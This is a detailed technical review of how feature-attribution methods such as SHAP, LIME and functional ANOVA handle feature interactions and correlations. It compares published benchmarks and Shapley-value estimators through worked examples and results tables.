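When features are correlated, the result depends on how the averages fill in the features that aren't fixed. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes baseline, marginal and conditional versions, which correspond to the three kinds of value function. The marginal and conditional versions are the same when features are independent, and *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) notes that the marginal version then reduces to standard functional ANOVA.

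Bordt and von Luxburg consider f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The marginal decomposition has main effects x₁ and x₂ and no interaction. The conditional decomposition has main effects (1 + ρ)x₁ and (1 + ρ)x₂, plus an interaction of −ρ(x₁ + x₂) that corrects for counting the shared part twice. The conditional Shapley value of the first feature is (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂. At ρ = 0.5, the first feature would get −0.25 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, even though it is at its average and adds nothing to the output.

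When features are correlated, the variance shares of the main effects also don't sum to 100%, even in a purely additive model. At ρ = 0.5 the output has a variance of 3. The two marginal main effects have variances of 1 each, so together they appear to account for only two thirds of the output variance. The two conditional main effects have variances of 2.25 each, which add up to 150% of it.

Generalized functional ANOVA, which Giles Hooker formulated in 2007, avoids the spurious interaction by requiring each interaction term to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its features. It finds no interaction in x₁ + x₂ at any ρ below 1. The R² of the best additive approximation can then replace the variance share. It measures how much of the variation in predictions the best sum of single-feature curves can reproduce.

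That number can hide interactions, though. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* that if x₁ and x₂ are highly correlated, the product in x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ behaves partly like a square, and the main effects absorb some of it. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, the best pair of single-feature curves reproduces 99% of the variance of x₁x₂ alone. Marginal replacement breaks the correlation, and on the resulting masked inputs neither feature has any effect on its own. So a model can be almost additive on its data but not at all additive on the inputs SHAP uses.

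### Three measures and their faults

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced the H-statistic in 2008. Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, describes two forms, one for a pair of features and one for a single feature against all the others. The pairwise form uses the same quantities as iBreakDown, the joint effect Δᵢⱼ and the interaction term Iᵢⱼ, but adds them up over the dataset:

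H² = Σ Iᵢⱼ² / Σ Δᵢⱼ²,

after shifting every effect so that it averages zero. A value of 0 means no interaction and 1 means that the pair has no main effects. AND with balanced features scores 1/3.

The H-statistic divides the variance of a pair's interaction by the variance of the pair's joint effect, so large main effects can hide an interaction. If independent features take the values 1 and −1 equally often, x₁x₂ has an H² of 1, but 10x₁ + 10x₂ + x₁x₂ has an H² of 0.005, even though the interaction is the same size. *REPID* (2022) criticizes the H-statistic for this sensitivity to main effects. The statistic can also make a negligible interaction look large. In 10x₃ + 0.1x₁x₂, the pair x₁ and x₂ has an H² of 1, although its interaction accounts for 0.01% of the output's variance.

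The interaction strength measure (IAS) of Christoph Molnar, Giuseppe Casalicchio and Bernd Bischl covers the whole model with one number, the share of variance that main effects leave unexplained:

IAS = Σ (f(x) − m(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the average prediction and m(x) is that average plus the main effects. It takes the main effects from accumulated local effects. That method cuts a feature's range into intervals, measures how the prediction changes across each interval for the instances that actually fall there, and adds up the changes. Because it stays close to real instances, IAS measures interaction on the data and the H-statistic measures it under marginal replacement. For the product of two standard normal features, they diverge as the correlation grows:

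| Correlation | R² of best additive approximation | IAS | H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1 |

The last column is the relevant one for judging SHAP with marginal replacement. IAS also averages over all instances, so an interaction confined to a small group barely changes it. For example, second-class boys were 12 of the 1,716 males in the Titanic data, which include the crew.

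Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values explain a single prediction with terms for groups of up to n features. At n = 1 they are ordinary Shapley values. At n = 2 every pair of features also gets a term, and the method subtracts half of that term from the value of each feature in the pair. For the AND of two features, this assigns the whole contribution to the pair and leaves 0 for each feature. When n equals d, the number of features, the terms form a complete decomposition of the prediction.

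Stopping at an order below d can mislead in a new way. For example, the logical AND of three features, with baseline (0,0,0) and instance (1,1,1), has only one true term, a contribution of 1 from all three features together. The 2-Shapley values are 0.5 for each pair and −1/6 for each feature. They sum to 1, as they should, but they give every feature a negative main effect even though no feature lowers the model's output.

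Computation and sampling error also limit the method. Bordt and von Luxburg evaluate all 2^d subsets of the d features, and each evaluation is an average over data. With too few samples, the estimates show interactions that the model doesn't contain. For a nearest-neighbour model of commuting times, one three-feature term shrank from −0.027 with 500 samples per evaluation to −0.014 with 5,000 and −0.008 with all 133,549. The largest main effect changed much less, from 0.236 to 0.251. In a test on artificial checkerboard patterns, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it would have taken too many samples to be practical.

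### Measurements by model family

Bordt and von Luxburg compared types of model by the average number of features per term, weighting each term by its absolute size. Apart from the constant, an additive model scores 1 and a pure three-way interaction scores 3. They tested an additive model, boosted trees, a random forest and a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases. The datasets were two large US census tasks (income and commuting time), German Credit and the small Iris flower dataset, with 4 to 10 features each.

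The paper plots the scores without listing them and describes large differences between model families. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction but tended to predict less accurately than the additive model. The random forest also relied on interactions among many features in the income prediction that the paper examines in detail. Boosted trees are the paper's example of a model between an additive model and a pure high-order interaction. Some models evidently contain more interaction than accuracy requires, and including them in a benchmark can raise the rate at which additive explanations fail. The score is also biased because it adds up absolute sizes, so terms that cancel each other still count.

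Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give percentages of variance instead. They derived an explicit formula for the generalized decomposition and used it to approximate trained models on six datasets. Their four model families were:

- XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, with trees up to 10 levels deep;
- an ordinary neural network;
- explainable boosting machines, which have main effects and, in this case, ten automatically chosen pairs;
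- neural additive models, which give each feature its own small network and so have no interactions.

For each model, Ferrere and colleagues fitted polynomial-based terms to the predictions, using either main effects alone or main effects and pairs. The table gives the share of the variance in predictions that these terms reproduced:

| Dataset | XGBoost | Neural network | Explainable boosting | Neural additive |
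|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 0.92 (pairs) | 0.91 (pairs) | 0.96 (pairs) | – |
| California Housing | 0.86 (pairs) | 0.88 (main only) | 0.89 (pairs) | 0.94 (main only) |
| Census Income | 0.91 (main only) | 0.94 (main only) | 0.90 (main only) | – |
| Electrical Grid | 0.89 (pairs) | 0.95 (pairs) | 0.99 (pairs) | 1.00 (main only) |
| Pima diabetes | 0.85 (pairs) | 0.99 (pairs) | 0.97 (pairs) | 1.00 (main only) |
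| Superconductivity | 0.86 (main only) | 0.89 (main only) | 0.88 (main only) | – |

Ferrere and colleagues report that main effects and pairs together exceed 0.8 everywhere. Main effects alone reached 0.86 to 0.94 in the seven cases where they used nothing else and the model wasn't additive by design. For the eleven models where they added pairs, they don't report a figure for main effects alone.

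Interactions don't account for all of the missing variance. The neural additive model for California Housing has only main effects, yet the method recovered only 94% of its variance. The explainable boosting machine has no interactions beyond pairs, and the method recovered 89%. The estimates for main effects are therefore better read as lower bounds, and XGBoost's 86% on the same data is weak evidence of interactions among three or more features.

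Main effects probably accounted for most of the output's variance in two of the eleven models with pairs, the neural network and the explainable boosting machine on the Pima data. Ferrere and colleagues check whether each pair's term is uncorrelated with the main effects of its features, but only for pairs that account for at least 1% of the output's variance. The check returned exactly zero for both models, which suggests that no pair was large enough to test.

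These high shares don't show that SHAP explanations of the models are reliable, because Ferrere and colleagues measured them on real instances. The California Housing neural network's two most important features, latitude and longitude, are strongly correlated because the state runs from north-west to south-east. Single-feature curves can absorb much of an interaction between such features, as they did for the product in the earlier table. Marginal replacement, by contrast, would combine the latitude of San Diego with the longitude of San Francisco and evaluate the model at a point in the Pacific.

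In the Bike Sharing dataset, SHAP attributions to single features include interaction effects. Ferrere and colleagues compared the average size of each feature's main effect with the average size of its SHAP attributions. The second feature in their tables, apparently weekday, had 1.5% of the total main effect in XGBoost but 9.9% of the total SHAP attribution. In the neural network, the figures were 2.1% and 10.2%. A reader who took the SHAP figure as the effect of weekday alone would overstate it five- or sixfold. The gap is probably because the day of the week changes the hours at which people ride but hardly changes the average number of rides. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) also found that a related feature in bike-sharing data, "working day", had two-way interactions but no main effect.

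### The accuracy gap

If additive models predicted as well as unrestricted ones, practitioners could use them and have exact additive explanations. The scores that Ferrere and colleagues report allow a comparison on three datasets:

| Dataset | Neural additive | Explainable boosting | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Electrical Grid | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
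| Pima diabetes | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The scores are accuracy for classification and R² for regression. The additive model trails the best model by 8 points on California Housing, 10 on Electrical Grid and 3 on Pima. The explainable boosting machine, with only ten feature pairs, closes most of the gap on California Housing and more than half of it on Electrical Grid. Some of its advantage may come from better main effects, since it builds them from trees rather than neural networks. On Pima, the explainable boosting machine scores best, and unrestricted models gain almost nothing.

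Bordt and von Luxburg similarly report that additive models did fairly well, but that some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex datasets. Neither study includes tabular foundation models (networks pretrained on many tables), so the results may not apply to these models.

### When two accurate models give different reasons

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 datasets: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and logistic regression, which is linear in log-odds. A hypothesis class is the set of functions a type of model can represent, such as all linear functions. For test instances on which all five models predicted the same class, the study ranked the features by their SHAP attributions and correlated the rankings for each pair of models. The rate it reports is easy to mistake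 for a failure rate of additive explanations.

Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. In the Adult income data, the top features were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and years of education, sex and age for logistic regression. The two models' top three features differed on 199 of 200 instances.

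This disagreement doesn't mean that either explanation is wrong, as Thackshanaramana says. Suppose one model returns x₁ and another returns x₂, so both predict 1 for the instance (1,1). With baseline (0,0), the first model's explanation gives all the credit to x₁, and the second's gives it all to x₂. The rankings are opposite, but each explanation predicts its own model's outputs perfectly. Conversely, the explanations of two identical XOR models agree completely, but both have an R² over masks of −1.

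The overall rate also depends on which models are compared, even on the same datasets. With four tree models and one linear model, 4 of every 10 pairs contain a tree model and the linear model. Thackshanaramana reports substantial disagreement in 55.6% of those pairs, which, combined with the overall rate, implies roughly 22% for pairs of tree models.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between model classes to interactions in the data and offers a theorem that the gap vanishes when there are no interactions. The theorem can't be right as stated. If risk is high for the young and the old and low in between, a tree model can learn the curve but a linear model can't, so their attributions for age will differ even without interactions. The disagreement rate therefore can't be used as a measure of interaction strength.

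The study computed attributions with TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so its comparisons across model classes also reflect any differences between the tools. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all models on five datasets, the gap in average correlation fell from 0.261 to 0.078. He attributes the drop to LIME's linear approximations, but using a single tool could also explain part of it.

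A second experiment, which was meant to rule out training noise, gave the models identical training data on each of 20 datasets. XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed substantially in 61.9% of cases, while two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. The two seeds probably produced the same model, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling. Comparing different tree programs is more informative, and their average correlations ranged from 0.587 to 0.734.

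### What a fair sample of datasets would need

The three studies drew on quite different samples:

| Study | Datasets | Instances per dataset | Features per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and von Luxburg, model comparison | 4 | 150 to 152,149 | 4 to 10 |
| Ferrere and colleagues | 6 | 768 to 48,842 | 8 to 81 |
| Thackshanaramana | 24 | 208 to 45,211 | 4 to 856 |

All three studies used familiar public datasets, and none chose them at random from the tasks where people use additive explanations. A fair sample would need to deliberately vary several properties of the datasets.

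A flexible model can fit noise in a small dataset as if it were interaction. On Pima, which has only 768 instances, XGBoost and the neural additive model were about equally accurate. But main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced only 85% of XGBoost's variance, the lowest figure that Ferrere and colleagues report. Estimation error may account for some of the remaining 15%, but a deep tree ensemble fitted to so little data could easily contain interactions that don't improve its predictions. An additive explanation would still misrepresent those interactions.

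The number of features affects what a study can measure. Exact methods have to evaluate every subset of features, so they suit datasets with few features. Approximations can also become impractical. The Superconductivity dataset has 81 features, which form 3,240 pairs. At the polynomial degree Ferrere and colleagues used, the pairs alone would need 324,000 coefficients for 21,263 instances, which may be why they modelled only main effects on that dataset. Rankings are also noisier on datasets with many features, because many of the attributions are near zero. Thackshanaramana found average agreement of only 0.287 between tree and linear models on datasets with more than 50 features, but interactions may not be the cause.

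When features are correlated, each model needs two measurements of interaction, one on real instances and one on masked inputs. If the two differ widely, the measurement on masked inputs predicts how well SHAP with marginal replacement will perform, while the one on real instances is closer to what users will encounter.

The hardest property of a task to establish is whether modeling interactions improves prediction. The direct test is to train an additive and an unrestricted model with equal care and compare them on new data. A shortcut is to check whether two groups of features predict better together than the sum of what each predicts alone, but *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that this can miss interactions. The gain from combining the groups equals the contribution of interactions minus a term for dependence between the groups' main effects.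 If the groups carry much of the same information, the two terms can cancel, and a task with many interactions appears to have none. The paper's method separates the terms with three additional model fits, however large the groups are. Benchmark designers could apply it to every candidate dataset before choosing, then report failure rates separately for tasks where modeling interactions improves prediction and tasks where it doesn't.

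## Tests on models whose true contributions are known

A researcher who writes a model as a formula knows in advance how much interaction it contains and what a correct explanation would be, whereas with a trained model the researcher has to estimate the first and can only argue about the second. In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) argued for using models with known explanations because an explanation can pass the usual check, reproducing the model's decision, while giving the wrong reasons for it. Guidotti therefore generated synthetic classifiers whose reason for each decision is known by design.

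A weaker version of the idea uses the formula only to generate data, then trains an ordinary model on the data and assumes that it has learned the formula. *OpenXAI* (2022) points out that if the model relies on different features from the formula, an explanation that correctly names those features counts as an error. The benchmark provides its own synthetic data to address this risk, but only using the formula itself as the model removes the risk entirely.

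Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, ran the largest test of the stricter kind. Each of their models is a sum of terms,

F(x) = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ,

where each term depends on one feature or on a small group of features. The true contribution of a group is simply the value of its term at the instance.

### Two thousand random formulas

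Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 such formulas by computer. They varied the number of features, d, from 2 to 1,024, and up to 95% of the features were dummies that did not appear in the formula. Each formula had at most half as many interactions as active features, and each interaction involved two or three features. The terms combine squares, cubes, roots, logarithms, exponentials, products, quotients and, occasionally, trigonometric functions. A typical formula is x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁. For each formula, they drew 500√d instances, with every feature drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1.

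They tested five explainers. Besides LIME, these were:

- SHAP in its KernelSHAP version, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets;
- SHAPR, a variant of SHAP that uses conditional instead of marginal replacement;
- MAPLE, which fits a local linear model and uses a tree ensemble to decide which instances count as near;
- PDP (partial dependence plots), which gives the model's average output when one feature is fixed.

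Several explainers often produced no explanation. SHAP explained 91% of the models, PDP 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. Some ran out of time or memory. Others, including LIME, made variants of the instance for which the formula is undefined, such as those requiring the logarithm of a negative number. Carmichael and Scheirer note that these failures distort the averages. For example, LIME seems to improve as the number of features grows, because the large models it could explain were the simple ones.

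### Matching terms to attributions

A model's formula may give a pair of features a single joint contribution, while an additive explanation gives each feature its own attribution. To compare the two, Carmichael and Scheirer's MatchEffects algorithm links a term of the model to an attribution whenever they share a feature, and groups everything that is linked directly or through a chain. It then compares the sum of the true contributions in each group with the sum of the attributions.

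At the instance (1, 2, 3), the three terms of f(x) = 3x₁ + x₃ + x₂x₃ equal 3, 3 and 6. The term 3x₁ shares a feature only with φ₁, so the two form one group. The terms x₃ and x₂x₃ form another group with φ₂ and φ₃, because x₂x₃ shares a feature with each of them and x₃ shares one with φ₃. MatchEffects therefore compares φ₁ with 3, and φ₂ + φ₃ with 3 + 6 = 9.

The two lists of group sums are vectors, here (3, 9) for the model, and Carmichael and Scheirer measure the distance between them in two ways. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it registers wrong proportions and ignores overall size. It is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Four possible explanations of the example score as follows:

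| Attributions (φ₁, φ₂, φ₃) | Group sums | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6 (Shapley values, baseline 0) | 3, 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, −91, 100 | 3, 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 0, 3 (interaction left out) | 3, 3 | 0.11 | 6 |
| 6, 6, 12 (everything doubled) | 6, 18 | 0 | 9.5 |

The second row is absurd as an explanation but gets a perfect score, because MatchEffects does not penalize any division of credit within a group as long as the total is right.

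Large groups make the test too easy, since an explanation that put the whole output into one group could never be wrong, so Carmichael and Scheirer added a second score, MaIoU. It measures how well the explanation's feature groups match the model's. For each link, it divides the number of shared features by the number that appear on at least one side, then averages within groups and across groups. The example scores 1 for the first group and 2/3 for the second, or 0.83 overall. But MaIoU depends only on which features are grouped together, so it is the same for all four rows.

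### What the five explainers scored

On the synthetic formulas, every explainer's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. SHAP stayed closest to the true contributions on both distance measures. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all of the explainers eventually fail, but they set no threshold for failure and report average distances rather than failure rates.

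They then trained models on four real datasets. Boston housing concerns house prices, COMPAS the risk of reoffending, FICO the repayment of credit lines and MNIST handwritten digits, of which they kept four and shrank the images to 12 by 10 pixels. To keep the contributions readable, they used only models that are sums of separate terms. One family was generalized additive models (GAMs), which fit a smooth curve or surface for each term. The other was neural networks with a separate small network for each term. These are the average cosine distances:

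| Dataset | Model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO | GAM | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| FICO | Neural network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
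| MNIST | Convolutional network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP's error on the tabular models is at most 0.003. LIME's error ranges from 0.062 to 0.949, and the highest value is close to what two unrelated vectors would give.

One column of the Boston data encodes the share of Black residents in each town, and the neural network used it to predict prices. SHAP's error for this feature was 0.13 times the interquartile range of the true contributions, compared with 3.04 times for LIME and 3.59 times for MAPLE. Carmichael and Scheirer report that MAPLE did not detect the feature's effect, so an auditor relying on it would have missed the model's use of race. All five explainers, including SHAP, reversed the sign of some contributions in their worst explanations of the MNIST network.

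The results also support Guidotti's argument. Carmichael and Scheirer added up each explainer's contributions, treated the total as a prediction, and checked whether the explainers that predicted best were also the most faithful. The rank correlation between prediction quality and faithfulness was 1.00 for the COMPAS network, 0.35 for the Boston network and 0.20 for the FICO GAM.

However, these tabular models contained little interaction. The MaIoU is 0.979 for Boston and 0.971 for COMPAS. Boston has 13 features, and a model with a main effect for each feature and one interacting pair would score exactly 0.979. The MaIoU is 0.659 for FICO and 0.5 for MNIST, where every term is a pair because each of the network's filters covers two pixels.

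Interactions can't explain LIME's range of scores either. For each dataset, the GAM and the neural network had the same terms involving the same features, yet LIME's error on COMPAS was 0.781 for one model and 0.062 for the other.

### Constants in the wrong place

Part of the gap between LIME and SHAP may come from how the benchmark converts their output into contributions. It multiplies each LIME coefficient by the feature's value. SHAP attributions measure departures from an average, so the benchmark adds the average of the true contributions back to each group.

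Suppose a model has the two terms x₁ + 5 and x₂ − 5. The constants cancel, so the model is simply x₁ + x₂, and training could have produced any other pair of constants that cancel. At (1,1) the true contributions are 6 and −4. LIME finds both slopes correctly and reports 1 and 1, at a cosine distance of 0.80 from the true contributions. If SHAP failed completely and returned two zeros, and both features average 0, the correction would turn the zeros into 5 and −5, at a distance of only 0.02.

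Carmichael and Scheirer found that some explained curves in the trained models had the right shape but were offset by a constant. How often this happened is unknown. Subtracting the average from the true contributions, and from every explainer's, would have removed the offset. Until someone repeats the comparison that way, the table is poor evidence about how much worse LIME is than SHAP.

### Why the additive form cannot be SHAP's problem here

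Carmichael and Scheirer ask whether additive explanations can handle models that are sums of terms. They conclude, with qualifications, that they cannot, especially when the terms contain interactions. For SHAP, however, the study's design rules out any error caused by the explanation's additive form.

Under marginal replacement, a model that is a sum over separate groups of features has a value function that is also a sum over those groups. Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, and within each group they must add up to that group's full change in output. So for every group G,

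Σ φᵢ (over i in G) = (the group's true contribution at the instance) − (its average).

Adding the average back gives the true contribution exactly. This holds for interactions of any order, because MatchEffects places all the features of an interaction in the same group. With exact Shapley values, SHAP's error would be zero on all 2,000 formulas.

For example, the Shapley values for the AND of two features are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to the true contribution of 1, so the error under MatchEffects is zero. But the same explanation has an R² over masks of only 1/3. The error caused by the additive form shows up only in tests that evaluate the features within a group separately.

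SHAP's errors in this benchmark must therefore come from the calculation. For the formula x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, Carmichael and Scheirer report an average cosine distance of 0.492 and a gap that widens steeply as one feature approaches 0. The formula has a single group and so few features that KernelSHAP can evaluate every subset, so the sum of its attributions should be off by a constant at most. A gap that varies with the instance suggests a numerical error, perhaps where the logarithm and the quotient diverge, or a fault in the comparison.

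The way removed features are filled in is a separate cause of error, as SHAPR shows. In the Boston data the features are correlated, so conditional replacement shifts credit between features in different groups, and SHAPR would depart from the formula's contributions even if it were calculated perfectly. In the synthetic data the features are independent, so conditional and marginal replacement are equivalent. SHAPR still did much worse than SHAP there when formulas contained interactions. This must be estimation error, because SHAPR has to learn the conditional distributions from the data.

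### Errors from too few samples

KernelSHAP fits a linear function to the model's outputs on a sample of subsets, with the constraint that the attributions add up to the full change in output. If the value function is additive, a sample just large enough to determine the linear function gives the exact attributions. If there are interactions, no linear function fits every subset, and the attributions depend on which subsets were sampled. This is the most likely reason SHAP's error grew with interactions in the synthetic formulas.

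Estimating Shapley values from a small sample of subsets can assign all the credit to a feature that has no effect. Suppose the model is the AND of features 1 and 2, and feature 3 has no effect. The true Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the sample contains only the subsets {1} and {2}, the model returns 0 for both, so the best fit sets φ₁ = φ₂ = 0. The attributions must sum to 1, so φ₃ = 1.

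Now add the complement of each subset, {2,3} and {1,3}. The model returns 0 for these too, but the fit must now minimise

φ₁² + φ₂² + (φ₂ + φ₃)² + (φ₁ + φ₃)²,

and the solution is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is exactly right. Practitioners had known for years that such paired sampling improves KernelSHAP. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, proved why: with paired samples, KernelSHAP returns the same Shapley values as a fit that includes a term for every pair of features. Pairwise interactions then cause no estimation error, whatever sample is drawn, as long as it is large enough for that fit.

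Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, gave the general explanation. Split the value function into an odd part and an even part,

v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2 and v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)] / 2,

where Sᶜ contains the features that S leaves out. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. For AND, the odd part is −0.5 with no features, 0 with either one and 0.5 with both. That is an additive function with slopes of 0.5, the Shapley values. For XOR, v(S) and v(Sᶜ) are always equal, so the odd part is zero everywhere and both Shapley values are 0. No amount of sampling would improve that explanation. Its estimate is already perfect, and everything the model does is in the part that Shapley values ignore.

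Both papers use these results to build better estimators. PolySHAP fits explicit interaction terms to the sampled outputs and then converts the fit into Shapley values. Adding these terms lowered the error on 15 value functions with 8 to 101 features, each tested on 30 instances. With paired sampling, the error fell only once terms for three features were included. These terms soon become too numerous as features are added (101 features form 166,650 triples), and the improvement was modest with 60 or more features. The second method, OddSHAP, uses boosted trees to find the most important odd-order interactions and fits only those.

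The table gives the typical error of an attribution (the square root of the reported mean squared error) at about 100 model runs per feature. Permutation sampling averages over random feature orders, and LeverageSHAP is an improved version of KernelSHAP. Errors are in the units of each model's output, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Model explained | Features | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | OddSHAP |
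|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (film reviews) | 14 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Boosted trees, Cancer | 30 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Boosted trees, NHANES (health survey) | 79 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Boosted trees, Crime | 101 | 1.6 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

With 10,000 runs, OddSHAP's mean squared error was at least 6 times lower than LeverageSHAP's on every value function tested, and 62 times lower on Cancer. A benchmark that used an older estimator with few runs may have recorded errors that a current estimator would mostly avoid. These results don't show how many explanations had a wrong sign or ranking because of estimation error, since even a small average error can reorder features whose attributions are close.

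Running the explainer again with more samples helps distinguish estimation error from the other errors. Estimation error shrinks because these estimators approach the exact Shapley values as the number of subsets grows, while errors from the additive form or the replacement rule remain.

### Other benchmarks use other truths

XAI-Bench, by Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, starts from data with a known distribution, such as correlated normal features. This makes it possible to calculate conditional replacement exactly, which real data never allow. One of its scores, GT-Shapley, is the correlation between an explainer's attributions and the exact Shapley values:

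| Setting | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | Break Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, additive labels, feature correlation 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| Decision tree, simulated wine data | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.06 |
| Decision tree, simulated forest-fire data | 0.87 | – | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

SHAPR beats SHAP on GT-Shapley, the reverse of Carmichael and Scheirer's result, because GT-Shapley compares explanations with conditional Shapley values instead of the model's formula. Those values are also an additive explanation, so the additive form can't cause a low score.

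Break Down's correlation of −0.13 in the first row, next to SHAP's 0.81, suggests a fault in the benchmark's code. Break Down and SHAP with marginal replacement give the same attributions for an additive model, and a network trained on additive labels should be nearly additive. One possible fault is that the code misreads the order of the features. Break Down lists them in the order it adds them, and a program that read the list as if it were in the original column order would produce scores near zero.

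*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) measures the true importance of each feature by experimenting on the trained model. For tabular data, it defines this as the change in output when the feature's value drops by 0.01. An explanation's score is the overlap between the true and estimated shares of importance, with a maximum of 1. On a network with three features, LIME scored 0.560, KernelSHAP 0.601, and the gradient (the model's slope along each feature) 0.980.

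The one-step test measures the change in output over a step of 0.01, which is nearly the definition of a slope, so the gradient's score is unsurprising. KernelSHAP measured the effect of setting a feature to 0. For the model x₁ + x₂ at (0.9, 0.1), its attributions would be 0.9 and 0.1, which are exactly right for that effect. The one-step test gives both features equal shares of 0.5, so the overlap is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. KernelSHAP can therefore score about 0.6 even when the model has no interactions and the attributions are correct.

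The third benchmark comes from Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, a paper that introduces a gradient-based explainer of that name. Katakam generated data with 20 features and three classes from a linear rule, a sparse nonlinear rule and a rule made up mostly of products, then trained a neural network on each. The score is the rank correlation between true and estimated importance, averaged over four runs:

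| Rule | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.707 | 0.642 | 0.696 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.516 | 0.511 | 0.358 |
| Interaction | 0.534 | 0.466 | 0.230 |

The drop from the first row to the last reflects a lower maximum score as well as the effect of interactions. Under the linear rule, 15 of the 20 features have a true importance of zero and so share a rank. An explainer that gives them small unequal values can't score above 0.76, even if it ranks the other five perfectly. Under the interaction rule, each class score uses only three or four features, which lowers the maximum to between 0.62 and 0.70. As a share of the maximum, LIME's score still falls sharply, from about nine tenths to little more than a third. SHAP's falls much less, from about 84% to between 67% and 75%.

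Katakam treats the rule that generated the data as the truth, so the objection in *OpenXAI* applies. On the interaction task, SHAP gave 50% of its total attribution to features that the rule does not use. But the network had fitted its training data perfectly, including the random noise in the labels, and reached only 84% accuracy on new data. It may well use the irrelevant features, in which case SHAP should attribute something to them. Katakam scores only correctly classified instances because the network may rely on different features when it is wrong, but it may also do so when it is right.

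### Two objections to known contributions

When a model contains interactions, its true contributions depend on a convention, and these benchmarks use different ones. One of Katakam's class scores is x₀x₁ + x₂. Suppose all three features are 1 at some instance and their averages are 0. Katakam multiplies each feature's slope by its distance from the average, which makes the three features equally important. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so x₂ ranks first. Carmichael and Scheirer give 1 to the pair x₀ and x₁ together and 1 to x₂. An exact Shapley explanation would get full marks in Carmichael and Scheirer's benchmark but lose marks in Katakam's.

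MatchEffects needs no rule for dividing a pair's contribution between the two features, but it therefore can't detect a misleading division, which is what a reader of single-feature numbers most needs to know about. The alternative is to openly adopt one convention and test only explainers that aim for it, as GT-Shapley does for estimators of Shapley values. This measures how accurate the estimates are, but not whether the Shapley values themselves would mislead.

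The other objection is that synthetic models may not resemble trained ones. Liu and colleagues concede that a gap almost certainly exists and try to narrow it by simulation. For the wine data, they drew artificial features with the same correlations as the real ones and labelled them with a nearest-neighbour model fitted to real wines. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to tests on real applications. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that the gap strengthens their conclusion, because ordinary neural networks contain more interactions, and higher-order ones, than their formulas. An explainer that explains the formulas poorly should therefore do no better on the networks.

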